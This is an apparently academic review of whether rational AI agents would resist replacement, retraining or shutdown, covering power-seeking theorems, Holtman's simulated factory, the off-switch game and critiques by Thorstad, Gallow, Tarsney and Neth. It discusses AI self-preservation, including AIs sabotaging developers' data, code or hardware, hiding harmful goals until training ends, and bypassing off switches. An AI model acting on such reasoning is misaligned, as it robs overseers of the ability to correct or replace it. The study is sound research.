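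The first AI could avoid this if it could copy its actual goal into the successor. But Salib points out that with present methods, a learned goal is spread across billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and nobody knows how to read it from them. The AI would have to solve much the same problem people face in aligning AI with what they want.

He also considers safer ways for an AI to improve. It might run millions of exact copies of itself, but copies with self-referential goals would compete, and large groups often behave in ways their members don't intend. It might move to faster hardware, which he regards as fairly low-risk, though he thinks a large change in speed could also alter its priorities.

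The bending and casting example is extreme because the successor's goal is worthless by the incumbent's standards. A smaller difference in goals might not matter. If the successor could process twice as much metal and bent half of it, the incumbent would get as much bending as before. The argument therefore holds only if goals shift a lot from one system to the next, relative to the gain in capability. Salib gives good reasons to expect some shift but doesn't estimate how large it would be.

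### Six orders of arrival

According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on its ability to improve itself, to recognise the risk that an improved system would pose to its goals, and to align an improved system with those goals. These three abilities can arrive in six orders, leaving aside ties. The table gives his initial assessment of the danger each order poses to people, before he considers how likely that order is.

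| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
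| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be good at machine learning research. Aligning a more capable system is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system that is misaligned than one that is aligned. He adds that most people can follow the argument about risk, while only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

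From this he predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. He is also somewhat reassured about the orders in which alignment comes before improvement, though they look dangerous. These orders would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI, and in that case people, who can already improve AI, should soon be able to align it too.

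One weakness is that this treats alignment as something an AI either has or has not solved, and assumes that the AI will wait until it has. The break-even condition suggests that it might not wait that long. If its successor is bad, the parcel scheduler can lose at most the 100,000 parcels it would have delivered itself, but there is no such limit on what it could gain from a good one. If an improved scheduler would deliver a million parcels, G is 900,000 and the threshold is 100,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1. The scheduler should then build its successor as long as the chance that the successor will deliver nothing is below 0.9. An agent would be more careful if its utility levelled off as the number of parcels grew, or if a bad successor could actively set back its goal. But for an agent that wants as much of something as possible, the prospect of a large improvement weakens the case for waiting.

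In a footnote, Salib considers an AI that has solved alignment and could build a stronger system without risk to its goals. The AI might still become obsolete and lose its place, but he says it "might accept replacement gladly" if the stronger system were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. One would expect this of an agent with an outcome goal, but it fits less well with his view that most goals will be self-referential. An AI that wants to bend metal itself might welcome an assistant that supplied the metal, but not a successor that took over the bending.

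### When somebody else builds the successor

Often, more than one agent can build an incumbent's successor, so the successor will come from an agent that does not object. If 20 AIs could each build a stronger system and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. People add to this selection for willing builders when they choose a model that will help train its replacement over one that won't.

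This selection argument changes d, the amount by which the incumbent can reduce the chance of replacement, but leaves V_rep as low as before. If someone else will build the successor anyway, refusing achieves almost nothing and isn't worth even a small sacrifice. The incumbent may do better to take part. Suppose the scheduler expects a successor built by others to deliver 20,000 parcels, but could train one itself that would deliver 60,000. If one of the two will certainly replace it, it should train its own, though it would rather neither existed.

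Salib discusses a version of this problem as an arms race. Human developers carry on partly because they expect their rivals to, and AIs might do the same. But he thinks AIs could find it easier to cooperate than humans do, because they might let one another read their code, and an exact copy can work out what its counterpart is likely to do. There may also be very few AIs at first. With three AIs instead of 20, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 88% to 27%.

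Salib acknowledges that people could still build the successor themselves. He suggests that AIs might try to stop them by corrupting their data, adding errors to their code or damaging their hardware. Besides the general danger of more powerful systems, AIs would have their own reason to do this, because people are likely to stop running obsolete models once they have better ones. But sabotage takes effort, people may discover it, and it only delays the successor unless it holds up every developer. The selection argument seems strong as a prediction about whether successors will appear, but it is less informative about how much trouble particular incumbents will cause in the meantime.

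### A simulated factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) calculates what an agent would do about successors in a small simulated world. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people change its goals. The simulated agent runs a car factory and decides at each time step whether to build petrol or electric cars. It receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, each petrol car is worth −2 and each electric car is still worth 1.

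The model treats a change of goal as the creation of a successor agent with a different reward function. The incumbent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

reward now + γ · V(r, next state)

where γ is the discount factor, which Holtman set at 0.9, and r is the incumbent's present reward function. V adds up future rewards. It predicts the successor's actions from the successor's own function, but scores them by r.

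In one set of simulations, the agent could change the reward for electric cars before the button press at the third time step, without reducing the number of cars it built in that step. It was indifferent to a new reward of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, because its successor would still prefer petrol cars, which had a reward of 2, and would do what the agent wanted. It avoided a new reward of 2 or more. A successor that valued both kinds at 2 might build either, and one that valued electric cars more would build the wrong kind by the agent's standards. The results were similar when the agent could change the reward for petrol cars after the button press. It was indifferent to a new reward of 0.5, which would still leave electric cars with the higher reward, but avoided a reward of 1 or more.

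The agent therefore objected to a successor with a different reward function only if the difference would make the successor act differently.

The agent would also accept a worse successor if it got enough in return. Holtman had added a correction to the agent's reward function that removed its incentive to lobby people about when to press the button. In another simulation, a character called the Bribal Cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it would delete this correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. Its successor then spent part of the factory's capacity on lobbying, but by the incumbent's own measure the free cars were worth more than the lost capacity.

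When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. The penalty gives the agent a reason to keep its function regardless of what a successor would do. But too large a penalty would lead an agent to spend heavily on protection from unlikely accidents, such as meteorite strikes, and to pay off anyone who threatened to alter its function, even if the threat was not very credible.

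These results follow from the model's assumptions and are a poor guide to how trained systems behave. The model's agent knows exactly how its world works and can search through every possible future. Much of its behaviour follows from the assumption that the successor's actions are scored by the incumbent's current utility function.

### Must the agent judge by its present goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question the thesis that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not means-irrational, because it never has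 a goal while failing to take the means that goal requires.

In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She had no cake to turn down on Monday night, and by the time her friend offered her some, eating it was no longer her goal.

The natural reply is that Ronya goes wrong on Monday night. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose her goal of painting it unless she presses a button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. Keeping her goal is a necessary means to achieving it, so she is neglecting a necessary means to a goal she has at the time.

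Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because any failure will then come after the agent has given up the goal. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, which an agent can neglect before any failure occurs. The critic seems to be right, since someone who cancels Friday's train ticket on Monday while still intending to travel makes the mistake on Monday.

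Another commenter, Petr, imagines two actions that each produce ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that looked only at the next step would be indifferent between them. An agent that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime would avoid the action that changes its goal, because it would make no more paperclips afterwards. Southan replies in the LessWrong discussion that it makes no difference whether the agent is short-sighted. The paper is about what instrumental rationality forbids, and doesn't predict what any agent will do. He also grants that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons.

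A third commenter distinguishes two kinds of maximising agent. One, like Holtman's, adds up the value of all future states according to the goal it has now. The other values each state according to whatever goal it has when that state arrives. The second kind would not protect its present goal, but it would want to switch at once to one that was very easy to achieve. In a separate exchange, a commenter suggests that the paper must assume an agent that either doesn't evaluate the future or doesn't use its present goal to do so. Southan denies assuming either. He suggests that an agent could use its present goal to look ahead, see that it will no longer have that goal, and regard later failure to achieve it as irrelevant, though he allows that this may still count as not judging by the present goal.

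This leaves a gap for an agent that maximises expected utility, because it has to assign a utility to every future. Suppose it assigns zero to whatever happens after it drops the goal. The result then depends on how the goal is stated. If Ronya's goal is to avoid turning down cake, she counts no refusals whether she keeps the goal or abandons it, so she has no reason to keep it. But the scheduler's goal is to have parcels arrive on time. It counts 100,000 parcels if it keeps the goal and none if it drops it before the first day, so it has a strong reason to keep it. The definitions of V_stay and V_rep assume that the agent judges the future by its present goal, which is still a substantive assumption about the agent.

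Even if the timing argument succeeds, it applies more to retraining than to replacement. A scheduler that loses its role to another agent loses its computers, its budget and its access to the vans. These are ordinary means, and Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to arrange to lack the means it will need. If the old scheduler keeps running somewhere else, it still has its goal when the successor starts delivering parcels late. The case is less clear if the company shuts it down, because its goal disappears along with its means.

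## The view that the general argument shows only a weak tendency

Whether an agent does better by staying in place depends on its goal and its successor, and an outsider may know neither. The outsider can still ask how many of the agent's possible goals would be better served by staying. If nearly all of them would, that seems a good reason to expect resistance from an agent whose goal is unknown. Several theorems provide such a count. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies about actual agents.

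### Counting the goals that favour staying

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent's action determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent is optimal, meaning that it always follows a plan that earns the most reward. In the result about shutdown, "the most reward" means the highest average per step over an unlimited future, so only the states the agent occupies in the long run matter.

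Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning every action in it leads back to it. An agent that shuts down receives the same reward at every step from then on, and that reward may be high or low.

Suppose an agent can choose shutdown or one of three other states, and can stay permanently in whichever it picks. We don't know its goal, so we treat each of the four states as equally likely to be its favourite. Three-quarters of the possible goals then favour avoiding shutdown. This share depends only on the number of alternatives, so with 99 instead of three, it would be 99 in a hundred.

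The general proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a reward function gives 3 to shutdown and 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, so that the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and A, the agent goes to A instead. These four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, and only 6 of them put the 3 on shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the arrangements. That fraction depends on the number of states in the example. Turner and colleagues prove only that, whatever numbers we start with, at least half of the arrangements make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown, provided that the agent could remain in at least one other state.

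The result concerns where agents end up, not every state they pass through. A robot may pause in the middle of a room, though it will tend not to stay there for ever. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so if it tends not to end up in one, it must tend not to enter one. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, though most are nothing like the game's own scoring.

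Turner and colleagues connect this to power, which they define roughly as the reward an agent can expect to achieve from a state, averaged over the goals it might have. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward it finds there. A position that lets the agent choose freely between two lasting states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. But the option with more power is not always better for more goals. In one of their examples, a route to three end states has more power than a route to two of them (3/4 compared with 2/3), yet it is the better route for just a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

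They also point out that "most" gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers try to specify good reward functions and will produce some arrangements more often than others. They add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The agents they study are optimal, which learned systems rarely are. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and find similar tendencies in many ways of making decisions, so long as changing the agent's goal or settings can redirect its choices.

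In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad shows that much depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine states, and A, B and C remain as before. Nine of the twelve possible favourites are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning three-quarters of goals favour going there.

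If we trust the count, we can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. We might reply that a sensible agent would hardly care which sheep-counting state it was in, but then we no longer treat every arrangement of rewards as equally likely, and the original count loses its basis too. A defender could plausibly say that the outside world contains far more differences that a goal could depend on than Dreamland does. But that is a claim about which goals agents have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

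### A successor that goes on acting

Replacement fits this model less well than shutdown does, because the world continues after the incumbent leaves, and the successor takes it to A, B, C or somewhere else. The table reworks the toy case for different successors. It assumes that each end state in a row is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and that the agent cares only about where the world ends up.

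| What follows replacement | Goals that favour staying | Goals with no preference | Goals that favour replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the world remains in a fourth state, shutdown | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A successor that always chooses B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A successor with the incumbent's goal and the same abilities | 0 | All | 0 |
| A successor with the incumbent's goal that can also reach a fourth state, D | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

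Replacement does not become more attractive just because a successor carries on acting. A successor that always chooses B gives the incumbent nothing it couldn't have got by staying, so no goal favours replacement, whereas a quarter of goals favoured shutdown. The reason to resist disappears if the successor's goal matches the incumbent's, whatever that goal is. Turner and colleagues' theorem can't represent such a successor because it varies the agent's goal while holding fixed what happens after each action. Here, changing the incumbent's goal would also change what the successor does.

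This is a serious gap because companies don't choose successors at random. A company that built one scheduler to get parcels delivered on time will probably build the next for the same purpose, even if training doesn't reproduce the goal exactly.

The count also mixes outcome goals with goals that depend on who does the work. If states record who holds the role, "parcels on time under the old scheduler" and "parcels on time under the new one" are different states. An outcome goal gives both the same reward, but most rearrangements of the rewards would give them different ones, producing a goal that depends on who is in charge. A majority of all arrangements may therefore favour staying even if few outcome goals do.

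### Goals that training leaves open

Developers shape an agent's goals by training it, so a count over every conceivable goal may be irrelevant. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible.

Several goals can fit the same training equally well, as with the AI that kept collecting keys it didn't need. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could learn to pursue either the coin or the end of the level.

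Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose its goal fits its training and makes shutdown the best choice. Now swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly and that, like shutdown, never occurred in training. The altered goal fits the training just as well, but the agent now prefers to carry on, because it can collect the high reward repeatedly instead of once. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour carrying on. With three such states this is 3/4, and with 99 it is 99%.

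The proof needs the agent to be patient enough for repeated visits to add up to more than a single one. It also assumes that

- the agent has learned a goal, which training picked at random from those that fit,
- no reward is negative, and
- the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it encountered in training.

Krakovna and Kramar describe these as simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. Ruling out negative rewards matters because an agent that expected only penalties would have reason to stop.

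The assumption that the agent never gets back to situations it knows from training fits replacement badly. A scheduler that has just read an email about its successor is in a new situation, but if it keeps its job it will return to the vans and depots it knows from training. Training has already shaped how it values them, so the fraction n/(n + 1) no longer applies. The scheduler may still resist replacement, because training may have taught it to value being the one that delivers the parcels.

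Thorstad objects mainly to the idea that an agent could easily have had the swapped goal. He puts the value of helping an old lady across the street at 1 and of robbing her at −100. The fact that these numbers can be swapped on paper doesn't show that he could easily have grown up with the reversed values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates more arrangements of values that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of an agent that has some capacity to learn values and reasonably good training.

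He also expects broad training to narrow the range of goals a system could acquire. A simple game-playing agent may come to want the wrong thing, but he thinks this is much less likely for a system trained on text from almost every area of human knowledge. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence that the model can recognise a bad interpretation of an instruction when asked, but weaker evidence of how it would act when pursuing a goal by itself.

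*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that good behaviour in training might not settle the matter. An agent with harmful goals could behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to seek that reward. Once it detected that training was over, it would pursue power more directly.

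If this is right, even very broad training could leave dangerous goals in place. But the argument is about how such goals might survive in an agent that already has them. It doesn't support the assumption that training selects at random among all the goals that fit, which the fraction n/(n + 1) requires.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants that we know nothing about an agent's desires and asks what follows if it is instrumentally rational. He calls his imaginary agent Sia. Each way the world might turn out, or "world" for short, gets a number for how well it would satisfy her desires, and chance determines these numbers subject to three conditions:

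- Every world has the same expected number.
- A number is as likely to fall a given distance above that expectation as below it.
- Learning the number for one world gives no information about any other.

Sia then has no bias between two acts if no further choices follow them. For example, if a scheduler can only resist or accept replacement, and will make no choices afterwards, its desires are as likely to favour resisting as accepting.

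This is consistent with what Turner and colleagues found. In the toy case with shutdown, the agent has four complete plans: shut down, or stay and go to A, B or C. Any one plan is as likely to beat another as to lose to it, but three of the four begin with staying. Gallow therefore finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later.

He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. When the numbers follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the acts under comparison lead to different worlds, an act A is more likely to be best the larger this quantity is:

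‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

Here P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia does A. The quantity is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. Suppose Sia has three options, one act of the first kind and two of the second. The act with the certain outcome has a probability of about 0.40 of being best, and each of the others has a probability of about 0.30. If all three had certain outcomes, each would have a probability of 1/3. Averaging over several worlds pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, so the act is less likely to be best.

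The remaining bias, which Bostrom predicted, is towards keeping one's present desires, and it is more relevant to retraining than to replacement. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fears about superintelligence.

The biases can also conflict. An act that leads to many later choices usually leaves more to chance, because it is harder to foresee what the agent will eventually choose. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he discussed with readers online, admitted he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Replacement can easily produce this conflict, because staying gives the incumbent more choices, but resisting may start a struggle with an unpredictable result, while handing over to a well-tested successor may leave little to chance.

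In Gallow's framework, each of n available acts also has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best. If a delivery scheduler can accept replacement, ask to stay or sabotage its successor, the probability that its desires favour acceptance is at least a quarter, and the same is true of sabotage. That figure for sabotage is not believable for real delivery software. We sample desires at random to find out what follows from rationality alone, and we shouldn't expect the resulting probabilities to match how often real agents do these things.

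It is doubtful that an agent's desire for one world gives no information about its desire for another. An agent that is pleased with 100,000 punctual parcels will be about as pleased with 100,001. Gallow acknowledges that critics will naturally object to how he spreads probability over desires, but he asks which distribution they would use instead. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that "most" goals favour survival.

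### When more power predicts the choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the traditional thesis and asks how much of it holds without detailed assumptions about where goals come from. His agents maximise expected utility. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely goal, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He measures power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about.

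How well power predicts a choice between two options then depends on how their ranges compare:

- If one range contains everything in the other and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the wider one.
- If the wider range extends beyond the other in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, because it can always shift a little more probability towards an outcome it likes.
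- If one range would contain the other only after we relabelled the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose the wider one, but may be no more likely.
- If the relabelled range fits inside the wider one with room on every side, the agent is again more likely to choose the wider one, but not certain to.

Gallow objected that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is trivially useful. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are mathematically elementary, but points out that they have consequences for behaviour. When one position extends beyond another in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

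Survival usually does well on these tests. An agent that survives could do nothing, which would produce roughly the same lottery as its destruction, so survival keeps that possibility and adds others. But doing nothing doesn't produce the same lottery as replacement by a better successor, because the 110,000 parcels that the successor would have delivered would not be delivered. Unless the old scheduler can hand over later, staying and being replaced each rule out results that the other allows. Neither range of results has to contain the other, and if neither does, the rankings may give no prediction.

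Tarsney proves that such gaps are unavoidable, because no ranking by power can both compare every pair of options and predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. An example with ten outcomes illustrates his proof. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

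An agent that dislikes just one outcome, valuing it at 0 and the others at 1, expects a value of 1 from ruling it out and 11/12 from the other option. An agent that wants just one outcome, valuing it at 1 and the others at 0, expects 1/9 from ruling something out and 1/4 from the other option. To predict which option an unknown agent will take, we need to know whether agents of its kind tend to be easy or hard to please, and that depends on how they acquire their goals.

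The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an expected-utility maximiser, and coming close to it is nearly as good. Such an agent will be tempted to seek that power unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require it to give up a great deal. But if AI agents are among many other powerful agents, as people are, seeking power will often be risky and will prevent them from getting other things they want. Tarsney thinks the thesis might be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do in that case. A delivery scheduler whose owner can switch it off is much closer to this situation than to absolute power.

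One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but they would defer to whatever any one of them suggested, so each has the power to get any pizza. Similarly, an incumbent could give up its role and keep nearly all its power if its successor would follow its instructions.

### From a useful means to a likely choice

Bostrom's argument also assumes that an agent has reason to do what would promote its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that this requires an account of what promoting a goal is, and he considers two kinds. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. On the other kind, whether an action promotes a goal depends on how well it fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports a dangerous form of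 instrumental convergence.

How we define promoting a goal matters in cases of replacement, because "more likely" requires a comparison. Keeping the old scheduler makes punctual deliveries more likely than leaving the job empty would, but less likely than hiring a better scheduler would. Whether staying promotes the goal therefore depends on which alternative we compare it with.

A defender can reply that an expected-utility maximiser already compares the options it faces. For replacement, the comparison is V_stay − V_rep, so the argument needs no separate notion of promotion. This reply works for expected-utility maximisers, but it doesn't support the looser version of the argument, which moves from "survival is useful for most goals" to "most agents have reason to resist" without specifying the alternatives.

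In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. Gallow draws a similar distinction between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. Goal Realization can be true while Goal Pursuit is false, because agents usually have several goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

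When the parcel scheduler faced a successor with another goal, resisting gained it an expected 24,000 parcels. Suppose it also cares about not deceiving the company, and would give up 30,000 parcels to avoid deceiving it. It then won't secretly sabotage the successor, though it may still ask to keep its job. An agent with a weak tendency to avoid replacement could therefore request and argue to stay, but never resort to sabotage.

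Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. He argues that Turner and colleagues' result does little to support it. An agent that avoids shutdown may be hard to stop once it is doing harm, but this doesn't show that it will set out to do harm. That criticism matters less for ordinary replacement, where Goal Pursuit is enough, because an agent can obstruct a handover without wanting to disempower anyone.

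Tarsney partly defends the thesis. An agent might be averse to seeking power for its own sake, but if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to be attracted to power. Agents could then still choose power more often than not, although we could no longer be certain that any particular agent would. He also mentions a worry like Thornley's, that developers can't be sure they have trained such a tendency out of an agent, but he doesn't know how much weight it deserves, because aligning AI systems may or may not be hard. Thorstad would deny that we know nothing about an agent's preferences, since we know a good deal about how developers train these systems and what they are trying to teach them.

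A small bias can still matter when the stakes are high. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason to take precautions even against an outcome one doesn't expect. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its scheduler will sabotage the handover, which would lose the company $10 million. The expected loss is $200,000, so the company should pay $50,000 for a check that would prevent the sabotage.

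But high stakes don't make resistance more likely. To justify its 2% figure, the company would need to know how developers trained this scheduler, or what similar systems have done when their owners replaced them. It can't derive the figure by counting arrangements of rewards or sampling desires at random.

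## The view that a rational agent can accept replacement

Developers have some control over an agent's goals, so they could try to build an agent that pursues its goals competently and still lets its owner replace it. They could make the agent uncertain about what its goals should be, so that it treats a person's decision to remove it as useful information. Such an agent still maximises expected utility. They could instead give the agent preferences that leave some futures unranked, including futures in which it runs for longer or shorter. That agent would no longer maximise expected utility in the standard sense.

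### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what the human's preferences are. The robot has a particular action in mind, and it can

- take the action at once, bypassing the human's off switch,
- tell the human what it plans and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch it off, or
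- switch itself off.

Suppose being off is worth 0, and the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. If the robot waits, and the human knows whether the action is good or bad, she will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better if it doesn't disable its off switch.

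The robot benefits from waiting because the human's choice is linked to the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off with the same overall probability of 0.4, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain the action is good. A robot that believes it knows the human's preferences exactly has nothing to learn by waiting, so it should wait only if it thinks the human never chooses wrongly.

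People do choose wrongly. If the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This equals 2, the value of acting at once, when e is 0.4. Because the possible gain and loss are the same size here, the robot should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it should defer only if the human's error rate were below 5%.

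Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model people as making most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They accept that some humans are too unreliable to defer to, and say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

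### When a person decides on a replacement

The same calculation applies if the parcel company is deciding whether to replace its scheduler. Suppose the scheduler's goal is to give the company whatever it wants. The scheduler assigns a probability of 0.6 to being worth 10,000 parcels more to the company than its successor, and 0.4 to being worth 10,000 parcels less. Blocking the replacement then has an expected value of 2,000 parcels relative to using the successor, while letting a fully informed company decide has an expected value of 6,000.

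V_stay is 2,000 parcels higher than V_rep before the company decides, but the company's decision is evidence about which system is better. If the company errs one time in ten, its choice of the successor lowers the probability that the scheduler was the better system to 0.06 / 0.42, or one in seven. V_stay is then about 7,100 parcels lower than V_rep, so the scheduler should accept replacement.

The decision gives the scheduler a reason to step aside only because its goal is to give the company what it wants. The same evidence would give the chess robot no such reason, so the argument requires an agent that wants to satisfy human preferences as well as being uncertain about them.

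The incumbent may also know something that the company doesn't. A scheduler might have seen its successor fail at one depot, for example, and conclude that the company would keep the old system if it knew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that in such cases an AI assisting a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. Letting the scheduler report the failure wouldn't necessarily make it defer. The paper finds that allowing limited communication can make an AI defer less, though it never lowers the payoff that the human and the AI can expect.

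### Neth's objections

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even an agent uncertain about human preferences may refuse to defer, partly because it may not value learning about them. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser foreseeably worse off. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that correct updating is computationally intractable in general, and that any physical system has reason to allow for faults in its own reasoning.

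An agent that does allow for them can sometimes maximise expected utility by refusing free information. For instance, a scheduler that knew it overreacted to single complaints might do better not to read any before planning the day's routes. Neth adds that agents may avoid information if they give extra weight to the worst outcomes or lack precise probabilities, but such agents don't maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense.

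Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that reasons perfectly. A personal assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks that the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But her answer may be misleading, because Rob mishears it or because Alice is lying, perhaps to herself. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth

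0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob tolerates so little error because it is already confident and wouldn't do Alice much harm if it were wrong.

With an error rate of 2%, Rob wouldn't mind hearing Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent can therefore value information about what people want without being willing to obey them. Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game, which was to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs may be just as hard to specify.

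Neth considers several replies. One is that designers might build the agent to assume that people never give misleading answers, but an agent that understood people so poorly would do badly at many tasks. Another is that an agent is right to ignore an unreliable answer. Neth accepts that this can look sensible if the agent's prior beliefs are reasonable, but not if they are strange. A third is that refusals would be rare. Neth responds that a single refusal could do irreversible harm, and that people often misrepresent what they want.

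Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result already required the human to be reasonably rational, so much of the disagreement is about how often that condition holds. The size of the incentive also matters. If Alice's error rate is 2%, Rob gains only about 0.3 by not asking her about a booking worth 40, and even a slight effort to bypass her would outweigh that gain. If her error rate is 10%, Rob gains 3.6 by not asking.

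An error rate of 1% or 2% seems optimistic for decisions about replacement, since companies often regret changing their staff or software. Uncertainty about what the company wants therefore gives a doubtful incumbent a good reason to leave, but it may not give a confident one enough reason. The incentive to defer also shrinks as the agent learns. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, it approaches zero as the robot becomes certain of the action's value, so a scheduler that had worked for the same company for years might see little reason to defer.

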